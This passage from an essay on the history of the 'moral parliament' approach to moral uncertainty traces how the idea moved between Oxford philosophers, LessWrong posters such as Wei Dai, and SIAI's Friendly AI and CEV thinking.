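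Another LessWrong text on moral uncertainty, last edited in February 2025, treats the subject in a way that doesn't require a parliament. It describes an AI for which eating cake is worth 8 units if Lee Harvey Oswald shot President Kennedy and 10 if he didn't. Because its designers have put both values on one scale, the AI can weight them by probability and add them. If it were 75% sure of Oswald's guilt, it would value cake at 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 10 = 8.5 units and would have a reason to study history.

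The approach requires that some conceivable observation could resolve the uncertainty. If the utility function depended on a coin toss whose result nobody could ever discover, the AI would behave as if it had a single fixed utility function. It may be that no observation could resolve Ines's doubts about total and average utilitarianism either. If so, the approach would turn them into a fixed mixture of the two theories, and the designers would have to choose the scale that Bostrom and Ord wanted to avoid.

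### Which way the ideas moved

The moral parliament came from Oxford. Newberry and Ord date Bostrom's first suggestion of it to 2006, about three years before LessWrong opened. This establishes who proposed the model, but not where everyone else's interest in bargaining came from.

Dai seems to have had his own reasons for studying it. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists two messages, "trade or merge?" and "Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers", that he sent in 2008 to SL4, a mailing list on advanced AI. The titles suggest that, months before Bostrom published the parliament, he was already thinking about how agents with different values could combine. In July 2009 he posted an introduction to cooperative game theory on LessWrong. Bostrom and Ord probably gave him a new application for ideas he already had.

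What LessWrong's readers contributed in return is harder to measure. They found cases that the model handles badly, and some of their suggestions resemble later academic work. The participant who suggested cooperative game theory was pointing to the field from which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt later took the Nash solution. But the Nash solution is an obvious tool for anyone modelling delegates who bargain, so two people could easily arrive at it separately.

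Cotton-Barratt already supported equal variance when he recommended it in Dewey's LessWrong thread in 2014. MacAskill's comment shows that Cotton-Barratt had persuaded him of it by 2012, so the idea did not originate in the thread, even though Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors did not publish their paper defending it until 2020. He had also already worked out his proof about circular preferences with Ord and MacAskill. The thread did prompt him to calculate in public how bargaining differs from normalisation, and he may have learned from the replies.

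Philosophers were slow to take up Dai's argument about the size of the universe. In the discussion that followed Ngo's question in 2019, Dai called it a central open problem for the parliament and found it strange that philosophers had worked on it so little. He didn't think Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's paper addressed it. Ord had told him that the forthcoming book on moral uncertainty contained nothing particularly relevant, because it included almost no thinking from after 2014. David Manheim replied that he and Anders Sandberg of FHI hoped to at least partly address the issue in a paper they were writing.

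People also carried ideas between the groups in ways citations would not record. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote a chapter together, and Muehlhauser and Helm thanked Dewey for comments two years before he started his thread. These ties make it likely that people at SIAI knew the parliament well, so its absence from the 2012 chapter looks more like a choice than an oversight.

### Part of SIAI's thinking, or a topic of discussion?

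The parliament arguably became part of SIAI's thinking about Friendly AI. Yudkowsky, SIAI's leading researcher, and Muehlhauser, its executive director, both took the idea seriously in 2012. The 2014 workshops on ensemble stability come closest to research on the parliament as part of an AI, because the participants worked on a design problem, but the workshops' results appeared only in a comment.

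The other reading is that the parliament remained an idea that people discussed and a few favoured. This fits the institute's work better, since its longest treatment of machine ethics doesn't discuss the parliament and its technical agenda doesn't list it as a subject. However, the few who favoured it included the two people whose opinions probably counted most at the institute.

MacAskill complained in 2012 that the parliamentary model was vague, and in 2021 Newberry and Ord still described it as a family of possible solutions. But vagueness doesn't fully explain why the model went no further, because Muehlhauser and Helm recommended CEV even though it was vague too. They admitted that nobody knew which method of extrapolation to use, whose values to include, or whether an AI could carry out the calculation.

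A better explanation may be that the parliament had a place only late in the plan, after an AI had extrapolated people's volitions. Nobody yet knew how to do that, and Arbital reserves CEV for a later AI. The parliament came closest to being part of the design in Arbital's reference to it for serious conflicts, and even there Yudkowsky later rejected Bostrom's lottery as the starting point.
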